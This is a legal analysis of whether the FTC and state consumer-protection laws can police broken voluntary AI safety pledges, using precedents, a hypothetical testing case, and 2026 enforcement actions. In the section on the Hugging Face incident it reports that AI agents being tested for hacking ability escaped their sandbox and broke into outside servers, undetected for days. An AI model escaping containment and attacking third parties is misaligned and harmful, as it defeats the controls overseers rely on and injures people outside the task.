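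The children's privacy case follows the same pattern. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, industry groups can run FTC-approved compliance programmes, known as safe harbors. The games company Miniclip joined one in 2009, and the group that ran it ended Miniclip's membership in 2015. According to the FTC, Miniclip kept claiming to be a member until mid-2019. The company settled in 2020 and agreed not to misrepresent its participation in any privacy or security programme run by a government or a self-regulatory body.

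These cases show that Section 5 can apply to voluntary programmes, but they are a weak guide to the AI pledges. Membership is easy to check against a list. The AI signatories did sign, so the question is whether they then did what they promised.

In a smaller number of cases, the FTC alleged that companies had broken the programmes' requirements. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking Safe Harbor's principles on notice and choice when it used Gmail users' information to launch a social network called Buzz. It made similar allegations against Facebook and Myspace. In two Privacy Shield cases finalised in January 2020, against Global Data Vault and TDARX, it alleged that the companies had let their certifications lapse and had also failed to meet the programme's requirements.

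The two cases about advertising codes also concerned performance. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over tracking cookies on Apple's Safari browser. The FTC noted that Google had said it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose how they collect data. Google was a member, but the FTC alleged that it had not made the disclosures. The case is a limited precedent for AI pledges because the FTC was enforcing an existing order, not applying Section 5 to a voluntary code for the first time. JD Supra's *Google Settles Further Privacy Claims* explains that the charge about the code rested on the earlier settlement over Buzz, in which Google had agreed not to misrepresent its compliance with such programmes.

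GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, is a closer match. In 2023 the FTC accused it of falsely claiming to follow the principles of the Digital Advertising Alliance, another industry body. Those principles require a company to get consent before it uses health information for advertising. According to MediaPost's *GoodRx Fined For Allegedly Sharing Consumer Data With Ad Platforms*, the complaint alleged that GoodRx had used customers' health data to target advertisements without their consent. A complaint about an AI pledge could likewise allege that a company claimed to follow the pledge but violated it.

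Hintze Law's *FTC Takes Action Against Digital Health Platform GoodRx* describes this as apparently the first time the FTC had based a deception claim on a breach of those principles. The claim was one of many allegations. GoodRx had separately promised users not to share their health information with advertisers, so the FTC would have had a strong case without the industry code. The $1.5 million penalty was for breaking a different rule, about notifying people when their health data is disclosed.

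All the cases described so far ended in settlements, and Kelley Drye acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases do. This weakens the precedents considerably, because a settlement shows what the FTC is willing to allege, and a court might not agree. Google denied liability when it paid the $22.5 million, and one of the five commissioners, Thomas Rosch, dissented because of that denial. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, is an exception in the wider group of cases. The FTC ruled against it in 2019, partly over false claims about Privacy Shield, but the company was bankrupt and did not contest the case.

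### A worked example: no outside testing

In July 2026 the campaign group EPIC (2026) told the FTC that all seven original signatories had failed to keep their pledges. EPIC was arguing for state regulation of AI, and its accusation is not a legal finding. An invented case with clear facts makes it easier to see what the FTC would have to prove.

Suppose that in spring 2027 one of the seven companies hurries to release a new chatbot model, the most powerful on the market, without any outside testing. The company's website still displays the White House pledges of July 2023, including the promise of internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

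**Was there a misleading representation?** The pledge is an express claim that outsiders will take part in testing. The FTC would first have to show that the pledge applied to this model. It does on either reading of the 2023 scope clause, because the model is the most powerful on the market. If the model had been slightly weaker than a rival's, the FTC might have had to argue that ordinary consumers never saw that clause. The company might argue that later regulation had already ended the pledge.

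The FTC would then have to prove that no external testing took place. It could demand the company's records through a civil investigative demand, a subpoena it can issue before suing. The pledges may make this easier. Nonnecke (2023) argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that the promised testing and reporting would generate extensive documents for the FTC to use as evidence. The companies also promised to publish, for each significant new model, the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. If a company's report describes only tests by its own staff, the report would provide much of the evidence the FTC needs. If the company writes that the model "underwent extensive red-teaming" without saying who did it, the FTC could argue that the omission is misleading in light of the earlier promise.

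The FTC would have a much harder case if the company had hired a single consultant for an afternoon of testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the pledge lists subjects for testing, including biological and cyber risks, but no minimum number of testers or hours, so the company could say it had done what it promised. The FTC would then have to show, probably with a survey, that consumers reasonably expected more.

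The page could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that outside experts test the company's most powerful models before the public uses them. But someone who subscribes in 2027 may never have seen a page from 2023, which weakens the FTC's case. The case would be stronger if the company had mentioned its White House commitments at the launch, or if its sales staff had sent the page to business customers. However, business customers are more likely than individual users to have read the full text, including its limits on scope, so it would be harder to argue that the page misled them.

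The FTC would start with a presumption that the claim was material, because it is express and concerns safety. The company would try to rebut that presumption by showing that people choose chatbots for price and quality and don't know who tested them. That may well be true of most individual users. The FTC's best reply would probably be purchasing questionnaires from businesses, particularly banks and hospitals, if these asked about independent testing. The company's own advertising would also count as evidence, because a business that advertises a feature presumably thinks customers care about it.

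On these facts, the FTC would have a credible case, but success would not be certain because the company would have other defences, including the argument that a pledge made at the White House is not commercial speech.

Now suppose the same company is accused of breaking another 2023 pledge, to "prioritize" research on the risks AI poses to society, after cutting its team working on those risks from 60 people to 40. The FTC would struggle at the first step, because it could not identify a fact the company had misrepresented. A company with 40 researchers might still be prioritizing the work, and the pledge sets no budget or headcount to measure against. It also sets no deadline, a gap that *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) criticises across the commitments.

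The word "prioritize" does not give a company complete immunity. If it had closed the whole team a week after the White House event, and internal emails showed that it had already planned to do so before the event, the FTC could argue that the company never intended to do what it said. But companies rarely leave such strong evidence, and most cases would fall somewhere between these two.

### What the FTC could win

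If the FTC brings the testing case and the company settles, a consent order would bind the company even though it admits no wrongdoing. If the company refuses to settle, the FTC can bring the case before its own administrative judge and seek an order to stop the deception, or ask a federal court for an injunction.

An order can do more than forbid a company to lie again. The 2011 order against Google over Buzz required the company to set up a privacy programme and have independent auditors review it every two years for twenty years. An order in the AI example could similarly require outside testing of new models, which would make the company's pledge a legal duty.

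A first offence would usually bring no fine. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the FTC cannot normally obtain civil penalties when an advertiser has broken only the general ban on deception, but can when the advertiser has broken a specific FTC rule or an existing order. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Each day of a continuing failure to obey an order counts as a separate violation, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes, so a company that ignored one requirement of an order for a year could owe up to about $19.4 million.

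That is a small sum for a large AI developer. Google's $22.5 million penalty was then the largest for violating an FTC order, and it equaled about four hours of the company's revenue that year. But the penalty can be far larger when a breach affects many people. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its earlier privacy order.

The FTC has another route to penalties for a first offence, but it would probably not help in this example. Under its "penalty offense" authority, the agency can seek fines from a company that knew its conduct was unlawful because the FTC had already ruled against the same conduct in another case. Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You* describes how the agency establishes this knowledge by sending companies notices of such rulings. The earlier ruling can be against a different company, but it cannot be a consent order. Since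 the FTC settled almost all its cases over voluntary programmes, it has very few rulings to cite in a notice about broken AI pledges.

Refunds have also become harder to obtain. For decades the FTC asked federal courts to order refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such awards. The FTC can still seek refunds under another section of the Act, but where no specific rule applies, it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Even then, if a company broke a pledge to have outsiders test its model, it is not obvious how much money a subscriber lost as a result.

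Customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. Federal appeals courts have held since the 1970s, in cases such as *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), that only the FTC can enforce it. If the agency's leaders decide not to act on a broken pledge, nobody can use Section 5 to force them to.

### State consumer-protection laws

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, which lawyers often call a UDAP law, for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices". Kelley Drye was broadly right that these laws match Section 5 on what counts as deception, but their remedies can be very different, as these examples show.

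| | Maximum public penalty for a first violation | Can consumers sue? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Usually none | No |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Yes, if they lost money or property; they can recover what they lost to the company but not damages |
| New York, General Business Law § 349 | $5,000 per violation | Yes, for their actual loss or $50, whichever is greater |
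| Texas, Deceptive Trade Practices Act | $10,000 per violation | Yes, if they relied on the deceptive claim and suffered a loss |

The state penalties are smaller per violation than the FTC's $53,088, but they apply without an earlier order and can add up quickly. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each violation and counted each misleading communication, including brochures and sales conversations, as a separate violation.

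An attorney general could try the same approach with an AI developer that had repeated its testing pledge in thousands of sales presentations. Violations would be harder to count if the pledge had appeared once on a website. The judge might find one violation or one for every customer who read the pledge, so the penalty in California could be $2,500 or many millions of dollars.

State officials can also act when the FTC does not. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, where the attorney general and local district attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without federal approval. The FTC's proposed AI policy includes a theory that federal law overrides some state AI laws, and Arnold & Porter expects considerable uncertainty for companies until a court tests it. The theory is less likely to be used against a general ban on deceiving customers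 than against a statute written for AI, because the general ban applies equally to all businesses.

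## What could defeat a deception case over a safety pledge?

The company in the invented case promised outside testing and then released a model without any. It could admit this and still win by arguing that the pledge was vague, that it was sincere in 2023, that customers did not care, that it was addressing the government, that the Constitution protects its speech, or that it had since dropped the pledge.

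In 2026 the FTC issued two documents that bear on several of these arguments. In July it proposed a policy under which broad marketing by AI companies can amount to a factual claim. But in December it told a court that oil companies' broad environmental marketing was not likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

### Vague wording

An AI company that argues that its safety pledge was puffery can now quote the FTC. In 2020 the District of Columbia sued Exxon Mobil, BP, Chevron and Shell, alleging that they had misled consumers about how their products cause climate change. The *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, filed as a non-party, supports the companies. Newsroom America's *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case* (2026) reported the filing on 3 December, when the case was still pending.

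In its brief, the FTC describes the companies' advertisements about corporate reputation, sustainability and brand identity as "classic" puffery. It cites a 2004 federal appeals court decision that the slogan "America's Favorite Pasta" was too subjective to be a claim of fact. The brief does not bind the court, and the FTC could argue something different in a later case. But under the District's consumer statute, judges must give "due consideration and weight" to the FTC's reading of Section 5, and any AI company that the FTC sued would cite the brief in its defense.

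The brief concerns oil companies, so applying it to AI pledges requires inference. A developer would argue that it made its White House pledge to improve its reputation, and that the pledge is like the oil companies' sustainability advertisements. This argument should work for the promise to help "address society's greatest challenges", and probably for the promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks. It fits the testing pledge poorly. The FTC dealt separately with claims that particular fuels were "cleaner" or "greener", and defended those because the companies had qualified them. A promise that outsiders will test each new model is more like a claim about a fuel than one about a company's values. The developer would therefore need to find a qualification that covers its model, such as the clause that limits the 2023 pledge to models above the current frontier.

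In July the FTC had been much less forgiving about marketing. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns developers not to steer their models away from accurate answers without telling users. The FTC reasons that AI companies' advertising leads customers to expect truthful answers, so a company that secretly trains a model towards some other aim is likely to deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC finds the representation needed for a deception case in years of explicit and implicit marketing. Reed Smith (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that AI companies advertise products that "distill all of human knowledge to solve problems, large and small".

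If a boast like that can help create a factual claim, a promise of outside testing surely can too. The two FTC positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the proposal concerns product marketing, while the brief's puffery section concerns company image. An AI pledge is hard to place in either category because it describes how a company will behave but applies to each product it releases.

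Some of the many criticisms of the July proposal could help a company accused of breaking a pledge. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that often warns against excessive regulation, replied that the major developers never promised perfect accuracy. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", Anthropic's consumer terms warn of material inaccuracies, and Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical or legal advice. ICLE thinks that Grok's description of itself as a "truth-seeking AI companion" resembles puffery. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the FTC does not police claims that nobody can objectively verify.

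These criticisms do little to help a company that skipped the outside testing it promised. ICLE accepts that the FTC may investigate whether AI companies "honor their concrete representations". The disclaimers it lists also don't address outside testing. A customer warned that a chatbot makes mistakes still doesn't know that nobody outside the company tested it. A puffery defense should therefore work for the vaguest pledges but not for pledges to do something specific, such as testing a model or hiring an auditor.

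The FTC may never adopt the July proposal. The consultation closed on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The consumer group NCLC urges the agency to abandon the proposal in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, and Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, call it a "spurious use of Section 5". Even if the FTC adopts it, the effect would be limited, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out.

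### Sincere promises

A promise is a lie if the person making it does not intend to keep it, so the company would say that in July 2023 it fully intended to bring in outside testers. A later change in circumstances does not turn a sincere promise into a lie.

Some courts are receptive to this argument. In *Crawford v. Ace Sign* (1996), a Texas business sued under the state's consumer-protection law after it paid for a Yellow Pages advertisement that never appeared. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was only a breach of contract. It reasoned that if failing to perform proved the original promise deceptive, every breach of contract would become a consumer-protection case. An AI signatory could make the same argument, but a judge might find it less persuasive where there is no contract and the customer has no other claim.

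The FTC has an easier task than a private plaintiff because Section 5 does not require it to prove that a company meant to deceive. The FTC's 1983 policy statement lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, and even ICLE includes a misleading "promise" as a possible basis for liability.

The FTC can also call a broken promise unfair instead of deceptive. Until 1975, the pest-control company Orkin sold termite guarantees with an annual fee that was never supposed to rise. In 1980 it began raising the fee for about 207,000 of these customers. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's ruling against Orkin in 1988, and the agency did not have to show that Orkin had been insincere when it sold the guarantees. But an unfairness case requires a substantial injury to consumers. Orkin's customers could point to higher bills, while someone who subscribed to an untested chatbot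 that worked normally would have little injury to show.

A better reply to the timing defence is that the company may have made the promise more than once. A company that leaves a pledge on its website repeats it to each new visitor. If its managers decided in March 2027 to skip outside testing but left the pledge up, their sincerity in July 2023 hardly matters, because visitors in April read a statement the company knew was untrue. The defence is much stronger for a company that affirmed its pledge once, at the White House, and never repeated it to customers.

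### Customers' indifference

Materiality may be the hardest element for an enforcer to establish. The FTC normally presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to customers, but its brief in the District's case against oil companies gives companies new ways to resist that presumption. In it, the FTC argues that no presumption of materiality applies to the oil companies' statements, and that the District cannot merely speculate that consumers "might" have behaved differently.

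The FTC cites *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013) in its discussion of the presumption. Environmental groups had sued Washington State officials for failing to limit greenhouse gases from five oil refineries, and a federal appeals court held that the link between those emissions and the groups' injuries was too weak for them to sue. Many of the risks named in the AI pledges, such as help with biological weapons, would likewise threaten everyone, whether or not they used the product. An AI developer could therefore argue that a promise to test for such risks is no more about the customer's own safety than a promise to cut emissions is about the driver's. This extends the brief beyond its subject, but a good defence lawyer would make this kind of argument.

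It would remove only one of the FTC's two presumptions, because a pledge to use outside testers is still an express claim. But if the company offered evidence that customers did not care about the pledge, the FTC would need evidence of its own.

*Kraft v. FTC* suggests what evidence might be enough to show that a claim is material. Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, without making clear that processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. In a survey, 71% of respondents rated calcium as a very or extremely important reason for buying the slices, and the appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the claim was material. For a broken pledge, the FTC would want a similar survey about outside testing. The Reuters/Ipsos poll on public worry about AI companies would not be an adequate substitute, because people can worry about a whole industry and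 still choose a chatbot for its price.

Without such evidence, the company has a good chance of winning on materiality in a case about individual subscribers, but a lower chance if business customers had asked about testing.

### A pledge addressed to governments

The company could also argue that it addressed its pledge to the president, not to consumers. A New York ruling gives this argument some support. Law360's *Energy Companies' Win In NYC Greenwashing Suit Affirmed* reports that on 8 October 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's suit accusing BP, Exxon and Shell of deceiving consumers.

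Climate Litigation Database's *City of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp* summarises the city's two claims. The first concerned advertisements for three lines of gasoline. The appeals court found it implausible that even the least sophisticated consumer would expect to drive on these fuels without producing significant emissions. The trial judge had gone further in January 2025 and also dismissed the statements in these advertisements as "aspiration, opinion, or puffery". The second claim concerned the companies' statements about their clean energy investments and the climate benefits of natural gas. The appeals court held that the city's Consumer Protection Law did not cover those statements because the companies had not made them in connection with a sale of consumer goods or services.

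The second part of the ruling could help AI companies. A promise made at the White House seems even further from a sale than an oil company's publicity about clean energy, so a case over it under the same city law would probably fail. The first part is much less useful to them, because the court relied on nearly everyone knowing that burning gasoline contributes to climate change. Hardly anyone outside an AI company knows who tested its latest model, so a false statement about the testing could mislead customers.

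The ruling is also narrow. The judges did not follow decisions from other states because the city's law was "narrower in scope" than the statutes there. Section 5 covers deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce" and does not require a link to a particular sale. Similar climate suits have survived elsewhere. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Allows Connecticut Attorney General's "Greenwashing" Case Against ExxonMobil To Continue* (2025) describes one, and the District of Columbia's suit is another. The D.C. Superior Court granted part of BP's motion to dismiss, but the case continues, with its next hearing on 5 January 2027.

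The FTC's brief suggests a subtler version of the audience defence. The FTC argues that "net impression" applies to representations that a consumer sees together, not to a company's accumulated messages over many years. Kelley Drye had relied on net impression to answer the objection that the pledges were too loosely worded. If a court followed the brief, an enforcer could not combine a ceremony in 2023, a blog post in 2024 and a product launch in 2027 into one misleading message unless customers had seen all three together. Otherwise, the enforcer would have to find the deception in a single web page or sales presentation.

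Both versions of the defence depend on the company keeping the pledge away from customers. A company that prints the pledge on its subscription page can hardly say that it was speaking only to the president, and the FTC could find the misleading impression on that page alone.

Another problem is that a deception case would do little for victims who never bought anything. Suppose criminals use the untested model to shut down a hospital that has no dealings with the developer. Deception law protects people's choices as consumers, and nobody misled the hospital into choosing a product. The FTC might still win an order requiring outside testing in future, because it needs to show only that the pledge was likely to mislead customers about something material. The hospital would have to find another legal claim to recover its losses.

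### Free speech and *Kasky v. Nike*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech from government punishment, including much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law used to prosecute a man for falsely claiming to have won the Medal of Honor. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection, and misleading commercial speech gets none. A company that had broken its pledge would therefore want a court to treat the pledge as a contribution to public debate.

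Nike tried a similar defense. In the 1990s critics accused the company of using Asian suppliers that underpaid and mistreated their workers. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, alleging that Nike's responses contained false statements. Two lower courts rejected his suit because they considered Nike's statements part of a public debate.

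In May 2002 the California Supreme Court revived the case by four votes to three. The majority held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, based on the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes and clothing, its audience included buyers, among them the universities, and it was making factual claims about its own operations, which it was in a good position to check. The court did not decide whether any of the statements were false.

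Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard argument in April 2003 and dismissed the case in June without answering the free-speech question. Nike settled that September by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike had told the truth. The 2002 ruling remains the law in California, but someone in Kasky's position could no longer bring the same suit. In 2004 California voters restricted private claims to people who had lost money or property, and Kasky had claimed no such loss.

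The parallel with AI pledges is close on two of the three points, since the signatories sell AI products and the testing pledge concerns their own operations. The audience is harder to classify. A president is not an ordinary customer, even if federal agencies buy AI models, but a company that posts the pledge on its website is also addressing potential subscribers. California's courts would probably treat the posted version as commercial speech but might hesitate to treat the original announcement that way. Their view matters because the state's attorney general has jurisdiction over four of the main signatories.

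Other courts need not follow California. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the US Supreme Court decided whether a contraceptive maker's pamphlets were commercial speech by considering whether they were advertisements, whether they referred to a product and whether the company had an economic motive for sending them. A pledge doesn't look like an advertisement and often names no product for sale, so a federal judge could easily decide that it isn't commercial speech.

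Even then, the Constitution would not protect a company that knowingly lied to get people's money. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to pursue fundraisers who kept 85% of donations and had allegedly told donors that most of the money would go to veterans. Illinois had to prove that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead. ICLE cites the case to emphasise how heavy that burden is. The burden would protect a company that made its pledge sincerely and broke it later, because the state could no longer ignore the company's intentions.

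Much of the free-speech criticism of the July proposal does not apply to safety pledges. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news itself. These are serious objections to letting an agency judge a chatbot's answers. But an official doesn't need to judge what a chatbot says to check whether its developer hired outside testers as pledged.

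### Changing or leaving a pledge

A company can avoid most of these arguments by announcing that it no longer follows the pledge, which none of the three texts forbids. A customer who subscribes after reading a clear notice that a developer has stopped using outside testers can hardly complain of deception. The FTC's July proposal likewise allows a company to avoid deceiving customers by telling them the truth about a model's aims. Reed Smith notes that the FTC would want such disclosures to be clear, conspicuous and repeated.

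Openly withdrawing a pledge gives a developer less protection against complaints from existing customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then began renting the information to marketers, and later changed its privacy policy. In 2004 the FTC accused the company of deception for breaking the original promise, and of unfairness for applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled. Someone who paid for a year of an AI service because of its testing pledge could make a similar complaint if the developer withdrew the pledge in the second month. The complaint would be weaker because a developer can offer refunds, whereas Gateway could not easily recall information it had rented out.

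Dropping a pledge quietly is riskier than dropping it openly. A company might stop the testing, delete the web page and say nothing, hoping that silence does not count as deception. The FTC's brief offers some support for that position, arguing that an omission is deceptive only if the enforcer can identify an express or implied misrepresentation. One of the decisions the agency relies on most is *International Harvester* (1984), in which the manufacturer had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when they opened the fuel tank. The FTC held that this omission was unfair but not deceptive.

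A developer that never promised outside testing could rely on that distinction, but one that promised it and then stopped is in a different position, because its pledge left the customers who read it with a false belief. Deleting the page avoids misleading new visitors but does not correct that belief in anyone who saw the page earlier.

The timing of a withdrawal also matters. If the invented company had announced before the launch that its new model would have no outside testing, the FTC would have very little basis for a deception claim. A notice posted a week after the launch would come too late for everyone who had already subscribed.

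## What have consumer-protection authorities done about AI safety promises?

Ten states have sued OpenAI over safety since June 2026, and the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. No court or agency has yet found that either company deceived anyone. As far as the complaints and press accounts show, the authorities are relying on what the companies told customers about their products and safety practices. None is known to have built a case on a government-brokered promise.

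| Date | Authority and target | Legal basis | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC: OpenAI | Section 5 | No announced outcome |
| 2024–2025 | FTC: Rytr | Section 5 | FTC cancelled its own order |
| June 2026 | Florida: OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer-protection statute, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Complaint filed, no known ruling |
| Summer 2026 | FTC: OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly also METR | Section 5 | Demands for documents and testimony, no complaint |
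| October 2026 | Eight states: OpenAI | Each state's own law, mainly over safety claims | Complaints filed, no known ruling |
| November 2026 | California: OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Complaint filed, no known ruling |

### The FTC from 2023 to 2025

The FTC was already investigating OpenAI when the company made its first White House pledges, so the pledges can't have prompted the inquiry. On 13 July 2023, eight days before the White House announced them, The Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had used unfair or deceptive practices on privacy and data security, or had harmed people in other ways, including by damaging their reputations. It asked about false claims about real people in ChatGPT's answers, and about a March 2023 bug that had exposed some users' chat titles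 and payment details. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a complaint or settlement from this investigation, though it can close one without telling the public.

Most of the AI cases that the agency did complete over the next two years concerned claims about what a product could do. Evolv had claimed that its AI-powered scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in a test cited by the FTC it was only 53% accurate on general text. Both companies settled. In September 2025 the agency also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, but this was an industry study, and the agency did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

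The Rytr case went further than the others, and the FTC later reversed it. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that produced customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the feature invented details its users had not supplied, which let them post fake reviews and mislead shoppers. Rytr agreed to a consent order that barred it from selling such a feature. Andrew Ferguson, then one of five FTC commissioners, dissented, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Ferguson argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general tool would discourage innovation.

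By the end of 2025 Ferguson chaired the agency, which vacated the Rytr order after concluding that the original complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The reversal would help a developer whose customers misuse its model. It would be much less useful to a company that had broken its own promise, because the FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool for deception, not of lying to its customers. Still, Rytr's experience suggests that if an AI company settled over a broken pledge, later commissioners might cancel the consent order at the company's request.

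### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first such case by a state. The office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Much of its factual account describes people who Florida says were harmed through ChatGPT, including a 16-year-old who killed himself and the victims of a shooting at Florida State University.

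The count on deception is the most relevant to safety promises. Florida's test for deception closely resembles the FTC's. The state alleges that OpenAI:

- assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, partly by describing safety as core to its mission;
- claimed that ChatGPT could carry out complex tasks reliably;
- gave the chatbot a false appearance of human feeling;
- claimed that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing;
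- failed to warn people of its dangers.

Some of these statements are easier to defend than others. OpenAI would probably defend the line about its mission as puffery, and could now cite the FTC's brief for the oil companies. An advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is closer to a claim about the product. Florida quotes it in the fraud count and argues that safety affects whether people subscribe.

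Florida's claims about testing rest on events in spring 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned when Google planned to release a new model, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to the day before, and compressed months of safety testing into one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. According to Florida, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors, and employees were dismayed to see the company treat it as an afterthought. Much of this comes from press interviews with current and former staff, so Florida would still have to prove it with documents and witnesses.

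The complaint also describes a broken pledge, though not a government-brokered one. OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of its computing power to a "superalignment" team that would work out how to keep very capable AI from turning against people. Florida alleges that the team received 1% to 2%, mostly on the company's oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved the team.

A percentage is far easier to check than a promise to "prioritize" safety research, but its wording can still be disputed. Florida dates the pledge to 2022 and describes it as a share of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement offered 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. A fast-growing company could keep that promise with a much smaller share of its later total. Florida includes the episode in its account of Altman's management, but not in the deception count's list of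 deceptive statements.

The Florida statute could weaken the sincerity defence, because a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so OpenAI could owe penalties even if its executives believed what they said.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, seven weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI disclosed a hack that it called "unprecedented" and that gave other authorities a different reason to examine its safety claims. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and another model that month, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step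 instructions, escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open-source AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the hacking went on for days and that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

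Within weeks, on 3 August, fifteen states responded with a letter to OpenAI demanding transparency (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The letter told the company to preserve its records and warned that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama, one of the fifteen, followed with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its own formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

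A deception case over the hack would have to be based on what OpenAI had told its own customers and the public about how it ran such tests, because OpenAI had not misled Hugging Face into buying anything.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began its own investigation in the summer of 2026. Zweifel-Keegan describes reports at the end of September that the investigation covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It reportedly examined safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes.

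CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed on 15 October that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. Each civil investigative demand is 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be comparing what the companies did with what they told customers, as it would in a deception case.

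On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its stock market flotation to investors, the agency sent demands for the company's executives to testify. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

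A deception case against METR would be unusual because it does not sell a chatbot to the public. The FTC may only want its records, since an outside evaluator knows what a developer allowed it to test. The agency has said it will send demands to more organisations, but it has not publicly accused METR, Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

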